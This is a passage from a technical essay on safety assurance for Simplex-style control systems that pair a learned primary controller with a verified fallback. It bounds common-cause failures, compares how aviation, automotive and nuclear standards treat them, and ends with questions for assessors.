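If we assume that the system always fails during the event, the first term is q. The second is at most C + P_A × P_B, provided that the assessor estimates C, P_A and P_B for demands without such an event. The bound is therefore

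P(system fails) ≤ q + C + P_A × P_B.

C is a doubt about a mistake that is present on either every demand or none, while q is the frequency of a condition, such as ice, that occurs on some demands.

The table starts with q = 10⁻⁴, C = 10⁻⁵ and P_A × P_B = 10⁻⁵, and then makes one change at a time.

| Change | Bound on system failure |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| B becomes a hundred times less likely to be imperfect | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
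| The event happens half as often | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The system survives four events in five | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The event doesn't affect the primary, which still fails once in 1,000 demands | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

More proof work on B hardly changes the result, because B's proof doesn't apply during the event. The last row assumes causal independence, so the event that disables the fallback doesn't affect the primary, and the bound is only a sixth as large.

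The fourth row depends on evidence that the system survives. Testers can estimate how often it survives by lowering the friction for both controllers at once, as long as the test speeds and distances match real driving.

In the earlier example of joint failure rates, one demand in 1,000 happened on ice. With that value of q, the bound is above 10⁻³, so no proof of the brake's software could support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands. The developers would have to keep the car off icy roads or show that the pair usually works on them.

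### What current rules ask for

Most standards require an analysis of common causes, but few put a number on them.

In civil aviation, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby repeat a common explanation for this figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If an aircraft has ten systems that can each fail catastrophically in ten ways, each of these 100 failures must happen less than once in a billion hours for none to be expected in the life of the fleet.

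Manufacturers can use that target only after showing that the failures whose probabilities they multiply are independent. This part of the argument is qualitative, and ARP4761A supports it with common mode analysis. Ashmore and colleagues report a warning in the software standard DO-178C that dissimilar programs can still share errors from work done before they diverge, such as writing the requirements. They also found an exception to the qualitative approach in MIL-HDBK-516C, an American military airworthiness handbook. One of its vehicle control criteria sets the probability of a common mode failure at 10⁻⁹, unless the buyer specifies another figure.

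For cars, ISO 26262 calls for a *dependent failure analysis*, which covers cascading failures and common causes. The result is normally a reasoned argument. The software part of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, requires a common cause analysis and "effective defensive measures" against every credible mechanism. According to the introduction to one of the standard's annexes, no algorithm for combining such measures will be right for every application.

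The standard closest to Simplex is F3269, *Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards body ASTM. It covers aircraft with a primary controller that developers can't certify by the usual methods. The monitor, the switch, the fallback and an *input manager*, which checks incoming data, must all meet an assurance level set by the aircraft's safety assessment. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that this should be the level the primary controller's job would have required. They add that a monitor and a fallback must be available at every operating point. Where either is missing, the developers must build it or prohibit operation there.

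These rules are useful for the first and third steps of the safety case, because they require developers to state where the fallback works. But a high assurance level is evidence of careful development, and a carefully developed fallback can still use the wrong braking figure. The input manager also deserves attention in the dependency graph, because it supplies checked data to both the monitor and the fallback.

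The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes into the most detail. In its *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), it tells its reviewers how to judge common-cause failures from hidden design defects in digital systems. The NRC holds that traditional design analysis can't predict how likely these failures are, although engineers can still work out their effects. An applicant can remove such a failure from further consideration in several ways.

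One way to argue that a common-mode failure will not defeat the safety function is to show that diverse parts of the system can each perform the function alone. These parts must not share a power supply, memory or communication module whose failure could defeat the function, or an engineering tool whose failure could affect both. Another way is to test every possible combination and sequence of inputs, which is realistic only for very simple devices. Two sensors with 4,096 possible readings each already produce nearly 17 million combinations, without counting the orders in which they could occur. A learned controller that uses camera images has far too many possible inputs to test this way.

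The reviewers also accept a *qualitative assessment* based on design features, the quality of the development process and operating experience, but only for systems of lower safety significance. For the most important systems, the applicant must either provide something stronger or deal with the consequences of the failure, for example with a diverse backup. Operators can serve as this backup if they have enough time to act and their controls connect downstream of the equipment that might fail.

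Numerical limits apply when an applicant argues that a failure adds too little risk to matter. One accepted calculation sets the probability of the common-cause failure to 1 and works out how much more often the reactor core would be damaged. The increase must be below one in a million per year, and the increase in large early releases of radioactivity must be below one in ten million per year. Suppose a plant needs the digital system once every ten years, and core damage follows whenever the other defences also fail. To meet the core damage limit, those defences must fail on fewer than one in 100,000 of the occasions when the system is needed.

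| Document | Field | How it treats common causes |
|---|---|---|
| ARP4761A | Aircraft systems | Qualitative analysis that supports a numerical target for accidents |
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | Qualitative, with dissimilar programs as extra protection |
| MIL-HDBK-516C | US military aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or the buyer's figure, in one criterion |
| ISO 26262 | Cars | Reasoned argument from a dependent failure analysis |
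| IEC 61508, software part | General | Required analysis, with defences against credible mechanisms |
| ASTM F3269 | Run-time assurance | Assurance level set by the safety assessment, and coverage of every operating point |
| NRC guidance | US nuclear plants | Qualitative for less important systems, with risk limits for some arguments |
| UK nuclear practice | British nuclear plants | Recommended claim limit of 10⁻⁵ |

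### Can anyone measure dissimilarity?

Critics can object, with good support, that an argument for independence rests on diversity, which nobody knows how to measure. The NRC warns that a published method for scoring a system's diversity has not been benchmarked and should not be the only justification. Ashmore and colleagues quote nuclear regulators from several countries, whose joint position is that current practice in choosing forms of diversity is "founded on engineering judgment".

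A safety case needs to establish whether each event would break the assumptions of both controllers, rather than give an overall score for how different the controllers are. For example, engineers can establish that dense fog blinds both a camera and a lidar without deciding whether the two sensors are 60 or 80 per cent different.

Ashmore and colleagues offer a grid for this kind of argument that rates eight protections against eleven criteria, most of them kinds of failure. They judge that restarting the software helps a lot if an unusual condition passes quickly, as when an aircraft breaks the sound barrier. If the condition lasts, as when an aircraft stays upside down, a restart would help little and different software would help only moderately. They rate wide and imaginative testing highest for lasting conditions. They acknowledge that the grid is subjective, but it shows which protection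 is supposed to work against which failure, so an assessor can challenge those judgements.

### Is q only a guess?

A second objection to the extended bound is that q is a guess about events nobody has seen. This is partly true, because although weather records can give the frequency of ice, no record gives the frequency of an event that isn't on the list.

Leaving q out amounts to guessing that it is zero, which is the least defensible value. Operating experience also gives some information about q. If a fleet has met 30,000 demands and none of them involved an unlisted event that falsified the fallback's model, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that such events affect fewer than one demand in 10,000. This holds only for similar roads and weather, and only if somebody would have noticed such an event. A falsified assumption usually leaves no trace unless the fallback had to act or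 a monitor was checking the assumption.

Developers can also reply by borrowing the NRC's calculation and setting q to 1. They assume that the event has happened and then show what else would prevent the accident. For the car on ice, a low speed limit might prevent it, or nothing might. This method needs no estimate of how often the event occurs, but it covers only events that someone has named, so the safety case still needs an allowance for the rest.

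A claim limit provides that allowance, but it rules out very ambitious claims. With C at 10⁻⁵, nobody could use the formula to claim one failure in 100 million demands. According to Littlewood and Rushby, either such claims deserve scepticism, or their own method is too crude for very reliable systems because C mixes real common causes with linked beliefs. Both may be true for a mature aircraft with decades of service. For a new learned controller on public roads, scepticism is the better conclusion, because the developers have little experience of what could make both controllers wrong.

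### Questions for the assessor

The following questions test the argument where it is most likely to be weak.

1. Where, when and in what conditions does the main claim apply, and what keeps the system from operating elsewhere?
2. How many assumptions did a second team add to the lists, and were any of them shared?
3. For each shared assumption that remains, what event would make it false?
4. Which single events make assumptions of both controllers false, including assumptions that look unrelated? What happened when testers imposed those events on the complete system?
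5. Which plant model does the proof of the fallback use, and did the monitor or the primary's training use the same one?
6. Does the case give separate values for C and q, with a reason for each? Would the claim survive if q were ten times larger?
7. What happens if the fallback acts when it shouldn't? Has any measure against false alarms made the monitor depend on the primary?
8. Which observations in service would show that an assumption is false, who looks for them, and who can take the system out of service the same day?
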